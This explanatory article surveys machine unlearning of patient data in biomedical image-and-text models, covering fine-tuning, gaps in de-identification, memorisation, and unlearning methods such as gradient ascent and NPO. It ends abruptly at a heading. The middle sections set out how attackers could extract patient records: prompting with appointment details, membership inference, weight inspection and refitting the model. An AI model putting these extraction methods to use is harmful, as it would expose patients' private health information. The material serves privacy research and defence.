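# Machine unlearning of patient data in biomedical multimodal language models: what it removes and what it leaves behind

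## What these models are and what unlearning is meant to do

A biomedical multimodal language model takes medical images and text as input and answers in text. A doctor can show it a chest X-ray and ask what is wrong, or ask it to draft the report. Examples include LLaVA-Med (from Microsoft), MedGemma (from Google) and Lingshu. Developers train such models on images and records of real patients, and the models can retain details about those patients. Machine unlearning changes a trained model in an attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data, without the expense of retraining it from scratch. A hospital might want this because a patient with a legal right to deletion asks for it, or because names were left in the training data by mistake.

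In this invented example, Ruth Alder, aged 61, had a chest X-ray at Northfield Hospital in March 2024. It showed a small left pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. Northfield later trained a model on its own records, including Ruth's, which had her name on it. She has now asked the hospital to delete her data.

### From an X-ray to an answer

Suppose a doctor gives Ruth's X-ray to the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma and asks whether there is fluid around the lung. (Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts.) The software resizes the image to 896 by 896 pixels and passes it to the vision encoder, a network of about 400 million weights that turns pictures into lists of numbers. The encoder cuts the image into a 64-by-64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and produces one list for each of the 4,096 patches. The next step averages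 the lists of neighbouring patches into a 16-by-16 grid, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes for Gemma 3, the general model from which Google built MedGemma. The resulting 256 lists represent the whole X-ray, and each covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels.

The language model cannot use these lists in the encoder's format, so the projector converts them. In Gemma 3 the projector is linear, in effect one matrix multiplication, and it turns each list into 2,560 numbers, the same length that the language model uses for a piece of text. (Some papers call the projector "merger layers".) The doctor's question also becomes a series of tokens, meaning words or parts of words, with 2,560 numbers for each. The language model receives image tokens and text tokens as one sequence and passes them through 34 layers. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) reports both the number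 of layers and the width of 2,560. The model then outputs a probability for every token in a vocabulary of about 262,000. The software picks one, perhaps "Yes", adds it to the sequence and runs the model again for the next.

CT scans are processed the same way, slice by slice. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the newer version accepts up to 85 slices in one query, or 21,760 tokens at 256 tokens per slice.

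If someone asks the model whose X-ray this is and it answers "Ruth Alder", it does so because its weights make those tokens likely to follow that image and question. It doesn't look Ruth up, because it contains no table of patients.

### Fine-tuning, and why deleting the record is not enough

Hospitals seldom train a model from nothing. They take a finished one, the base model, and continue its training on their own data, which is fine-tuning. For each example the training software measures how poorly the model predicts the right answer. *ICU-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning on private documents such as medical reports, uses the standard formula:

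$$\text{loss} = \frac{(-\log p_1) + (-\log p_2) + \dots + (-\log p_n)}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the correct answer, and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gives to those tokens, each based on the image, the question and the preceding part of the answer. In a made-up example, if the base model gives "Alder" a probability of 0.0001 after "Ruth", that token adds 9.2 to the sum. If fine-tuning raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.1. Training repeatedly moves every adjustable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

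The developer chooses which weights training can change. In *LLaVA-Med*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) first trained only the projector, on 600,000 biomedical images with captions. They then trained the projector and the language model together on written conversations about images. The vision encoder stayed fixed throughout, so it cannot have stored anything new, and any trace of a training patient would be in the projector or the language model. *ICU-Bench* trained all three parts, so a trace could be anywhere in the model.

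LoRA is a cheaper form of fine-tuning, and much of the research on unlearning medical data uses it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave each original weight matrix W₀ alone and add a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank *r* is small, and training changes only A and B. A full square matrix of width 2,560 has 6,553,600 weights. With a rank of 16, A and B together have 81,920, or 1.25% as many. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the base model until training begins.

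Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA gives back W₀, so if Northfield kept the added matrices separate, it could quickly remove what the model had learned from Ruth's data by dropping them. But this would also remove everything the model had learned from every other patient at Northfield, because A and B combine what it learned from all of them.

Deleting Ruth's row from the hospital's database is even easier, but it doesn't change the model, whose weights are a separate set of numbers. Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI*, make this point about hospital systems in general. An engineer can't find her record in the weights either. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, write that there is "no way to cleanly identify, target, and delete" a piece of information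 in a model's parameters. This is partly because one training update usually blends several patients, and every later update starts from weights that Ruth's record has already shifted. Without her, those later updates would have been different too, so there is no fixed "Ruth's share" to subtract.

The idea of unlearning began with simpler models in which a record's contribution can be subtracted. In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, Cao and Yang (2015) wanted a system to run "as if the data had never existed", so they rewrote learning algorithms to make the model depend only on a few sums over the training data. Forgetting a record then meant subtracting its term from each sum. For one malware detector, this took less than a second, while retraining took over a day.

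A language model does not reduce to sums of that kind, and unlearning reached biomedical multimodal models only in 2025. In June, *Forget-MI* (Hardan, Taratynova et al., 2025) presented what it describes as the first multimodal unlearning in healthcare, though its model was a classifier that sorts X-rays and reports into four stages of lung oedema. In August, *From Learning to Unlearning* (Xu, Yang et al., 2025) introduced the first unlearning benchmark for biomedical multimodal models that answer in text. In December, *Hierarchy-Aware Multimodal Unlearning for Medical AI* (Wu, Patil et al., 2025) added a benchmark that groups the data by institution, patient, imaging study and section of the report.

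### The model that never saw her

Researchers divide the training data in two. The forget set holds the examples whose influence should be removed, here every question and answer about Ruth, and the retain set holds the rest, whose influence should stay, here those about Northfield's other patients. A test set, which the model never trains on, shows whether it still handles new cases. In the privacy part of Xu and colleagues' benchmark, the forget, retain and test sets hold 351, 3,960 and 1,500 examples. The private details are fictional names, contact details and appointment dates, which software generated and GPT-4o worked into existing questions and answers about radiology images.

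The ideal result of unlearning is the retrained model, which is made by repeating the fine-tuning from the base model on the retain set alone. Four models therefore come up repeatedly.

| Model | How it comes about | Asked whose X-ray this is |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The developer's model, before any Northfield data | Cannot name Ruth |
| Fine-tuned model | Base model trained on the forget and retain sets | May answer "Ruth Alder" |
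| Unlearned model | Fine-tuned model after an unlearning method has changed it | Should answer as the retrained model would |
| Retrained model | Base model trained on the retain set alone | Cannot name Ruth, short of a lucky guess |

Exact unlearning retrains all or part of the model without the deleted data. Approximate unlearning adjusts the fine-tuned model in an attempt to bring it close to the retrained one. This closeness must be judged by behaviour, because training involves chance, such as in the order of the examples, and two runs on the same data end with different weights.

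The retrained model can still answer some questions about the forget set correctly. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Lingshu on X-rays and reports from 64 patients, whom they sorted into eight invented institutions, and then retrained it with a quarter of the institutions left out. The fine-tuned model had correctly answered 99.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the omitted institutions. The retrained one still answered 68.6% correctly, presumably because it could infer much of the answer from the X-ray and guess some of the rest. Likewise, a model that was never trained on Ruth's record may well report an effusion when given her X-ray, because the effusion is visible. If an unlearned model misses it, the unlearning has removed too much, and the unusual error might even reveal that Ruth's record was deleted.

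Bogen and colleagues distinguish two easily confused aims: removal, which takes the data's influence out of the weights, and suppression, which only keeps certain content out of the answers. A model that has learned to reply "I don't know" to questions about Ruth has suppressed her name, but the name may still be encoded in the weights.

Retraining also doesn't account for what the base model already learned. Porter and colleagues note that unlearning in a fine-tuned model deals only with what fine-tuning added. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists 231,483 examples from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of de-identified chest X-rays and reports, among the training data. Wu and colleagues built their benchmark from the same collection and ran it on MedGemma and Lingshu. MedGemma may therefore already have been trained on some of the X-rays it was later supposed to forget, though without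 the invented names.

### Two basic measurements

ROUGE measures the word overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. One common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts and calculates its share of the words in each. The score is an average (the harmonic mean) of the two shares. For example, if the reference is "The patient here is Ruth Alder", the answer "The patient here is Joan Miller" matches four of the six words and scores 67, although the name is wrong. The answer "Alder" reveals the patient's surname but scores 29.

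A high ROUGE score alone is weak evidence of memory. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning LLaVA-Med raised ROUGE on the forget set from 19.41 to 71.12, but it also raised ROUGE on the test set, which the model had not trained on, from 8.04 to 73.13. Much of the gain must therefore come from learning how the answers are phrased. A retrained model would show how much of the forget-set score came from memory, but their main comparison does not include one.

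Membership inference is a narrower test of whether a particular record was in the training data. The simplest form uses the loss from the formula above. If the model predicts Ruth's report much better than it predicts similar reports it never trained on, hers was probably in the training data. After perfect unlearning, the test could not distinguish her record from one the model never trained on. The person running the test needs a copy of the record, or something close to it, so the test reveals no new text. It can still do harm. If the training data came from a cancer clinic, anyone who learns that Ruth's record was in it also learns that she was a patient there.

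### Who might go looking

Unlearning is a security measure because someone may try to recover the deleted data. A method that stops one attacker can fail against another with more resources.

A stranger with a login to Northfield's system can only ask questions and see the answers. He knows nothing about the model's weights or how the hospital did the unlearning. He can ask what illness Ruth Alder had, reword the question many times, or ask in reverse which patient had a left effusion in March 2024. Such attacks predate chatbots. Cao and Yang cite a study of a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, in which an attacker with the model and some demographic facts about a patient could infer the patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy.

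A former colleague of Ruth's has the same login but also knows the hospital and the month, and may have a photo of the X-ray that Ruth once sent her. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker like this, who has some images of the person, or documents with the name blacked out, and tries to connect them. Wu and colleagues add identifiers to the question step by step (institution, then patient, then study) and check how much of the deleted report comes back. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests clues that never mention the target, by putting descriptions of related things before the question. If the system shows probabilities with its answers, the colleague can also run membership inference.

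A researcher at a partner clinic has the model's weights. This is plausible because anyone can download MedGemma, and a hospital may share its fine-tuned version. He can do everything the colleague can, but with no limit on questions and no log of them. He can read the exact probability of "Alder" even when the model never prints it. He can also record the activations, the numbers that pass between layers, and train a small classifier to find traces of Ruth in them, or compare the weights with those of the public base model to see what changed. If he kept a copy from before the deletion, unlearning does not protect Ruth from him.

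An engineer who can fine-tune the model can test whether forgotten information returns after further training. Training it on Ruth's own record would prove little, since that just teaches the name again. It is more revealing if training on other material brings back something the new data did not contain. Lin and colleagues try both kinds of training, with samples like the forgotten ones and with related data from elsewhere. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can do this, and some vendors sell fine-tuning as a service without releasing the weights. Forgotten information can also return unintentionally. Northfield will probably fine-tune its model again next year on new patients, and whatever that brings back will be available to the stranger with the login.

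## How patient data gets into a model and how much stays there

Northfield's training software gives the model only pixels and text, so anything that identifies Ruth must be in one or the other. Identifying details enter more easily through text, because radiology reports and clinic notes contain names, dates and places. A hospital that turns these documents into questions and answers copies those details into the training data unless they are removed first.

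Scanners save images as DICOM files, which combine the picture with a header of labelled fields. *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes identifiers appearing in the header's name and birth date fields, in free-text fields such as "Additional Patient History", and in private fields that each manufacturer defines. The vision encoder never receives the header, but a script that writes captions for training may copy from it, so a note such as "Mrs Alder, fell at home" can end up in the training text.

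Some machines also write the patient's name into the image itself. *Medical Image De-Identification Resources* (2025) describes this burned-in text as rare for most types of scan, but more likely in X-rays and mammograms, particularly digitised film. *A Multi-Dimensional Framework for Data Quality Assurance in Cancer Imaging Repositories* points out that software that cleans only the header leaves this text in place. The encoder then processes it with the rest of the image.

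A record can identify someone without naming them. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) note that a specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date can together identify a child with cancer. They also cite hospital discharge data from Washington State that had no names or addresses. Researchers used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to a single record each. Ruth's small effusion is too common to identify her this way, but a rare tumour might.

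The scan itself may identify the patient. Simkó (2026), in *MirrorNet*, trained a pair of networks to convert between medical scans and ordinary identifying pictures of the same people, and reports a "recognisable likeness" from a scan held out of training. If this result holds more widely, removing all the text would not make a scan anonymous.

### What de-identification misses

Hospitals usually remove identifiers from patient data before training. In the United States, many follow the Safe Harbor rule of the health privacy law HIPAA, which lists 18 categories of identifiers to remove. Jiang, Liu and colleagues argue in *Paradox of De-identification* (2026) that the rule suits tables of categories better than free-text notes.

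Palacios and colleagues measured how many identifiers automated tools miss. Annotators marked 5,322 identifiers in 100 notes from the cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital. TiDE, a purpose-built tool from Stanford, found 75.9% of them, though it ran without the list of known patient details it normally uses. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the language model with the best balance of misses and false alarms, found 96.0% and missed 211. Of these, 61 were local identifiers, such as the abbreviation "TCH" or the name of a building. When the researchers described such items in the prompt, the model found 48 of the 61.

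The language models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these and judged them all to be real identifiers. So the percentages above are shares of the identifiers the annotators marked, and the total number of identifiers is unknown.

De-identification tools also perform worse on notes from a new source. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a neural network that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes from another source, while simple dictionary tools found 97%.

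Results for images look better. In Pei and colleagues' challenge, ten teams cleaned 29,660 files containing invented identifiers and performed between 97.91% and 99.93% of the required actions correctly. However, those actions include keeping harmless fields and shifting dates consistently, so a team can score well and still miss a name. Only 244 of the files were X-rays, mammograms or ultrasound images, the types most likely to have text burned into the image.

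### What a model can keep from one record

If Ruth's name gets through, the trained model might reproduce a passage of her report word for word. It might instead link her X-ray to her name, or her name to her illness, and state the link in new words. Her record will also have made the model very slightly better at recognising effusions, as will thousands of other patients' records. Northfield wants to keep this improvement.

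Word-for-word copying is the easiest kind of memorization to count, but much of it is harmless. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) examined 800 passages copied by Meditron-7B, a text-only medical model, and found that 192 were the same website disclaimer.

A link between an image and its text is harder to detect. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients*, looked for one in BLIP, a general model trained on everyday photographs with captions. They shuffled captions among the training photographs, so that the model had trained on every photograph and every caption but not on these pairs. Their test, which examines how the weights would change in response to an example, separated true pairs from shuffled ones with an AUC of 0.855. (AUC is the chance that a test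 scores a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The test barely separated shuffled pairs from correct pairs that the model had never trained on, with an AUC of 0.610, so most of the signal seems to come from training on the pair rather than from how well the caption fits.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model has memorised a patient or is making an ordinary medical inference. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, studied EHRMamba2, which predicts the next codes in a patient's health record and handles neither images nor free text. Given a record with a very low count of CD8 immune cells, it often predicted HIV, an inference a doctor might also make. Given a 48-year-old with a history of falls and a quick discharge, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations.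 The researchers flagged this as possible memorisation, though falls alone weakly suggest heavy drinking.

To test a prediction, they change a personal detail, here the age, and run the prompt again. If the prediction disappears after a small change, the model may be recalling one person. In their two examples, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the prediction held for patients of similar ages, which suggests the model learned a general pattern.

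### Repetition, rarity and training passes

Before a language model outputs probabilities, it gives every token a raw score. If *z* is the score of the correct token and *p* its probability, the loss on that token changes with *z* as follows:

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

Training lowers the loss by pushing *z* up, with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*. The push is almost at full strength when "Alder" has a probability of 0.0001, and at a tenth of full strength when the probability is 0.9. A name that occurs once in the data gets one push per pass, and updates from other patients may partly undo it. The name gets ten pushes if it occurs ten times in one pass, or once in each of ten passes.

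Medical records contain a lot of repeated text because doctors paste old notes into new ones. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) found that 37.5% of the passages that a model had memorised and that were both revealing and unique to one patient appeared in more than one of that patient's notes.

More training passes lead to more copying well before a model is obviously overtrained. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Med-Llama-3, another text-only model, on hospital records for up to ten passes. Copying had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass. Diagnostic accuracy peaked at the seventh, when 7.53% of outputs had at least 30 copied tokens in a row, and by the tenth 11.61% did. A hospital that stops training at peak accuracy will therefore still have a model that copies. Larger models also copy more. On medical guidelines,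 the 70-billion-parameter Meditron had a copying rate of 21.78%, compared with 10.48% for the 7-billion version.

A rare fact contributes few updates to a model during training, and EHRMamba2 does generate rare codes less often than they occur in its training data. But once a model has learned a rare fact, that fact can narrow the possible patients to very few people. Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted EHRMamba2 with ages and codes that appeared only once in training. Two codes led to worrying predictions, but those codes were for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, which already reveal the kind of condition the test was looking for.

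Later training on other material doesn't reliably remove what a model has memorised. When Li and colleagues compared Meditron-7B before and after fine-tuning on medical exam questions, the two versions shared between 62% and 87% of their memorised guideline passages, depending on prompt length.

### How much attackers can extract

The clearest evidence of leakage comes from text-only training. Ronaghi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model, for three passes on 378,035 family-practice notes with the names left in. Each of the 26,948 patients had at least one sensitive diagnosis, such as HIV or depression. The attacker could only prompt the model, and the researchers varied what the attacker knew about the patient. They measured what share of each generated note came from runs of 30 or more tokens in that patient's real notes.

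An attacker who knew only the patient's age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children got 4.8%, compared with 85.6% for one who had the details of the latest appointment and the opening of the doctor's note.

The more worrying attacker is in between and has seen an appointment reminder, so he knows the patient's name and birth date, the date of the visit, the doctor and the practice. Ruth's former colleague might know as much. When the model was given these details, 95.9% of the notes it generated contained copied text, drawn on average from 2.81 of the patient's notes, so the details of one appointment can expose notes from other visits. The model also revealed diagnoses, with an AUC of 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV among the outputs that mentioned the condition.

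A model might guess some diagnoses from age and sex, so Ronaghi and colleagues repeated the test on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. With the appointment details, the AUC averaged over six diagnoses was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data. With only the public details, there was no difference. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the result. However, 36% of the copied tokens were standard template text. The model also had not been trained to act as a chat assistant, and that training might suppress some of the copying.

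Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who already has the beginning of the record. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health. The model copied at least 30 tokens in a row in 2.29% of cases when given the first 50 tokens, and in 28.17% when given 500. Before fine-tuning, the rate with 500 tokens was 7.24%, so some of the wording was predictable. Across 10,000 outputs, they confirmed 3,192 pieces of protected information from the records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names (which can be doctors' names) and 79 locations. Reading 200 outputs more closely, they found 30 more that their software had missed, though 23 were only the patient's sex. They also found 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of substance abuse.

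Results for EHRMamba2 were milder. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested it on MIMIC-IV, the de-identified hospital records it was trained on, with an attacker who could only prompt it. The AUC for three groups of sensitive diagnoses was between 0.55 and 0.62 with demographic details alone, and between 0.72 and 0.75 with the first 50 codes of the record. But those codes also give many clinical clues to the diagnoses, so the rise doesn't show how much the model memorized.

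None of these experiments used images, so they did not test whether an X-ray might work as a prompt the way an appointment reminder does.

### Membership inference on medical models

Researchers have tried membership inference on models that take images, with weaker results. Zhu and colleagues tested LLaVA-Med and a version of the general model Qwen2-VL that they had fine-tuned with LoRA on 1,000 medical images with text. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) provide a comparison without images in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*. They tested Llemr, which answers questions about health records, on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 others.

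| Model and training data | What the tester uses | AUC | Training examples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemr, MIMIC-IV (Nemecek and colleagues) | Token probabilities | 0.54 | 1.5%, with 1% false alarms |
| LLaVA-Med, figures from medical papers (Zhu and colleagues) | Outputs, best method | 0.64 | 12.9%, with 5% false alarms |
| LLaVA-Med, same data | Weights | 0.66 | 13.5%, with 5% false alarms |
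| Qwen2-VL, MedTrinity (Zhu and colleagues) | Outputs, best method | 0.59 | 10.7%, with 5% false alarms |
| Qwen2-VL, same data | Weights | 0.80 | 14.5%, with 5% false alarms |

For Llemr, the test found hardly more training examples than random guessing would. Rewording the questions made almost no difference, so an attacker would not need the exact text but would still gain little. Tonekaboni and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between EHRMamba2's training records and other records.

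Access to the weights helps a great deal with the fine-tuned Qwen2-VL. The tester also needs some examples already known to be in or out of the training data, which an auditor is more likely to have than an outsider. Even then, a test with an AUC of 0.80 gives poor evidence about any one patient. Among 1,000 training examples and 1,000 others, it would flag 145 of the training examples and 50 of the others, so about a quarter of its positive results would be wrong. The LLaVA-Med figures need extra caution because the comparison examples came from a different collection, so the test may be detecting differences between the collections instead of membership in the training data.

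### Planted and natural memorisation

Natural memorisation is what a model happens to retain from its ordinary training data, and it is difficult to prove. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, looked for traces of public test questions in open models. Two of their four methods suggested that medical models had trained on the questions, but gave the same result for BLIP-2, an older general model that is very unlikely to have done so.

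A third method looked for near-copies of test images in a large public collection. The researchers inspected the 20 images flagged by its stricter version and found the same type of view in different patients, with at most one doubtful case. The fourth method checks whether a model assigns a dataset a higher probability in its published order than when shuffled. On a public copy of the OmniMedVQA questions, it flagged all five medical and general models, including MedGemma, but not BLIP-2. This is good evidence that the flagged models were trained on the dataset, but not that they retain any particular patient's data.

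Researchers who study unlearning avoid this difficulty by planting the information themselves. Xu and colleagues (in their LLaVA-Med benchmark) and Wu and colleagues each fine-tuned a model on public images with invented patient details until it recalled them. In one question, Wu and colleagues ask whose record an image belongs to, and the answer is "Andrew Lewis". The researchers know exactly which examples taught the model this name, so they can retrain a model without those examples, and they expose no real patient.

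The drawback of planted facts is that models learn them unusually well. Wu and colleagues' benchmark has 20,480 questions for 64 patients, or 320 per patient on average, while a real name might slip into one report. Xu and colleagues also built their forget set from the examples whose answers a fine-tuned model reproduced most closely. They did this to discard badly written examples, but it also favours facts that the model learns easily.

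Planted facts are also recent, because the model is fine-tuned on them just before unlearning. A fact from a large training run may have been followed by millions of other examples. Zhu and colleagues suggest that recency is why their test works better on fine-tuning data than on most earlier training data, although the models and datasets differ too. An invented name also has no connection with the rest of the record. Ruth's real name occurs alongside her doctor, her town and perhaps her daughter, and any of these might still lead to her after her name is removed.

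It isn't clear which way this biases the results. A name that appeared hundreds of times in training may be harder to remove than one that appeared once, but the trace left by a single appearance may be much harder to detect, so a hospital could not easily tell whether it had been removed. Northfield's model falls somewhere between the two. Its fine-tuning was recent and narrow, as in the benchmarks, but Ruth's name was in one report and training made three passes, so the model would have had only three chances to memorise it.

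## Unlearning by further training

Fine-tuning made "Ruth Alder" a likely answer by changing Northfield's model in small steps. The most direct way to make it unlikely again is to continue training with a different objective. This requires the forget set, usually some of the retain set, and about as much computing per example as ordinary fine-tuning. The methods differ in the quantity they minimize. In the formulas below, *L*_F is the model's average loss on the forget set and *L*_R is its average loss on the retain set, so a high *L*_F means the model predicts the answers about Ruth badly.

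### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent runs fine-tuning in reverse:

$$L_{GA} = -L_F$$

Lowering this quantity raises the loss on Ruth's answers. Fine-tuning pushed the correct token's score up with a strength of 1 − *p*, and gradient ascent pushes it down with the same strength. If "Alder" has a probability of 0.9, the push is only 0.1, so forgetting starts slowly. The push grows to 0.91 at a probability of 0.09, and to 0.9999 at 0.0001, the probability that the base model gave "Alder" in the earlier example. Training therefore pushes hardest after the model has forgotten the answer, and it never finishes, because −log *p* can grow without limit.

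The extra updates do damage because the same weights also produce the answers about everyone else. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general performance quickly drops to zero and it writes gibberish. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, saw something similar when they tried to make OPT-1.3B, a small text-only model, forget harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches, it answered harmful questions with blank space or fragments. It also failed on ordinary questions, repeating "### Answer:" several times when asked which language all people in Europe speak.

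A high loss was a poor sign of forgetting. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful answers had passed 60, but the model still gave harmful answers, presumably because the loss measures only how unlikely the recorded wording is, and other wordings can stay likely. Northfield's model could become very unlikely to produce the recorded sentence about Ruth and still name her in a different one.

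Someone therefore has to decide when to stop the training. Researchers often study this on *TOFU* (2024), a text-only benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove 1% of this data, the model came closest to one retrained without that data at the sixth update, then moved away sharply. They found no pattern in the best stopping time across tasks. A hospital could find the best time by comparing each version of its model with a retrained one, but it could then use the retrained model instead.

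### Gradient difference and KL minimisation

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{GD} = L_R - L_F$$

Each update combines a step away from Ruth's answers with a step towards the written answers about other patients. KL minimisation replaces the retain loss with a comparison between two models:

$$L_{KL} = D_R - L_F, \qquad D = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Here *q*ᵢ is the probability the fine-tuned model gave to token *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the current model gives it. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *D*_R is its average over the retain set. If the fine-tuned model gave "effusion" a probability of 0.8 and "opacity" 0.2, and the current model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.19. The divergence is zero when both models give every token the same probability.

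The divergence changes each token's score in proportion to *p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ. The two models are identical at the first update, so this term has no effect until the model being trained drifts from the fine-tuned one. It improves on the retain loss by preserving the fine-tuned model's uncertainty as well as its answers. If that model, with good reason, split its probability between "effusion" and "opacity", KL minimisation preserves the split, while gradient difference trains the model to put all its probability on whichever word the report used.

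Yao and colleagues found that training on normal examples did not preserve performance well and that the divergence worked best. They also warn that the retained examples should have the same format as the forgotten ones. If Northfield forgot questions and answers about Ruth but retained only whole reports, the model might learn to answer all questions badly, including those about other patients.

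Both objectives still contain −*L*_F, which has no lower limit, so training can keep raising *L*_F indefinitely. The retain term has to counteract this throughout training, and it can protect only the kinds of answer that its examples cover. *TOFU* calls these baselines weak.

### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the push fade. It comes from a method called direct preference optimisation, which shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same question and trains it to prefer the better one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues kept only the worse answer, which for unlearning is the one to forget:

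$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\text{average of}\,\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer})}$$

The average runs over the forget set. The ratio *r* compares the answer's probability in the current model with its probability in a reference model, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The reference is the model as it stood before unlearning, trained on the forget and retain sets together, so *r* starts at 1. (When Wu and colleagues describe NPO, they instead give a model trained only on the retain set as the reference, which would require the hospital to have a retrained model already.)

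An NPO update points in the same direction as a gradient ascent update, but NPO multiplies its size by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{r^{\beta} + 1}$$

With β = 1, the weight starts at 1. When the answer is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, *r* is 0.1 and the weight is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. The table shows a one-token answer, "Alder", as its probability falls from 0.9.

| Probability of "Alder" | Push under gradient ascent | NPO weight (β = 1) | Push under NPO |
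|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.0009 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

NPO slows down greatly as training continues, but it never stops completely. For a simple two-class model, Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting point grows in proportion to the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Each doubling of the updates therefore adds a roughly fixed distance under NPO.

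β matters more for long answers. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a six-token answer becomes a tenth as likely when each token loses about a third of its probability. "Alder" might then still have a probability of 0.6, and the model would still print it, although the weight has dropped to 0.18. A smaller β delays the slowdown. With β = 0.1, the weight would be 0.89 after the same fall in probability. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applies NPO to models that take images, with β = 0.9 and the original reference model.

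On *TOFU*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues used a statistical test to compare an unlearned model's answers with a retrained model's. When they removed 20 of the 200 authors from Llama 2, only NPO with an added retain loss produced answers statistically indistinguishable from the retrained model's while keeping most of the model's general performance. Raising the retain loss's weight from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting, bringing the model closer to the retrained one, but raising it further to 5 made the match worse. The researchers suspect that the retain loss preserves the usual sentence patterns while NPO changes the facts inside them.

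The resulting model answers questions about forgotten authors fluently but wrongly. Unlearning usually counts as successful in this case, because a model retrained without the forgotten data does the same. Yao and colleagues argue that no answer is better than an incorrect one, which is a reasonable position in a hospital. A fluent but wrong diagnosis is worse than none, and a model that answers "Joan Miller" instead of "Ruth Alder" may be naming another patient.

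### "I don't know" tuning and LLMU

"I don't know" tuning gives the model a new answer to learn. The developer copies the forget set, replaces every answer with a reply such as "I don't know", and trains on this copy and the retain set:

$$L_{IDK} = L_R + L_{F \rightarrow \text{IDK}}$$

The second term is the ordinary loss on the replacement replies. *TOFU* uses 100 versions of the reply. Each update raises the probability of the reply's tokens, and the updates shrink as those probabilities approach 1, so training on this term levels off.

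A model trained to reply "I don't know" learns to start with "I" where it used to start with "The patient". This training does not lower the probability of "Alder" after "The patient here is Ruth", because those words never occur in the new data. An attacker who can supply the start of the answer might therefore still get the rest. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point that learning a new response template does not eliminate the original knowledge. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also saw models trained this way reply "I don't know" to common-knowledge questions.

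LLMU, the method of Yao and colleagues, combines gradient ascent on the forget set, training to give random, unrelated answers to the forgotten questions, and a penalty for diverging from the original model on normal data. With Llama 2, it cut the share of harmful answers from 54% to 1%, and the share of prompts that drew out text from a *Harry Potter* book from 81% to 1%. But in the book test the output was mostly one character repeated. Yao and colleagues accept this because they want to stop bad output and do not try to match a retrained model, so LLMU is not enough for a hospital that wants that match.

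Xu and colleagues use the name LLMU for a different combination, in which "I don't know" takes the place of the random answers:

$$L_{LLMU} = L_{KL} + L_{IDK}$$

The results below are for this version. Its "I don't know" tuning conflicts with the gradient ascent inside *L*_KL because the tuning has an endpoint and the ascent does not.

### Results on radiology images

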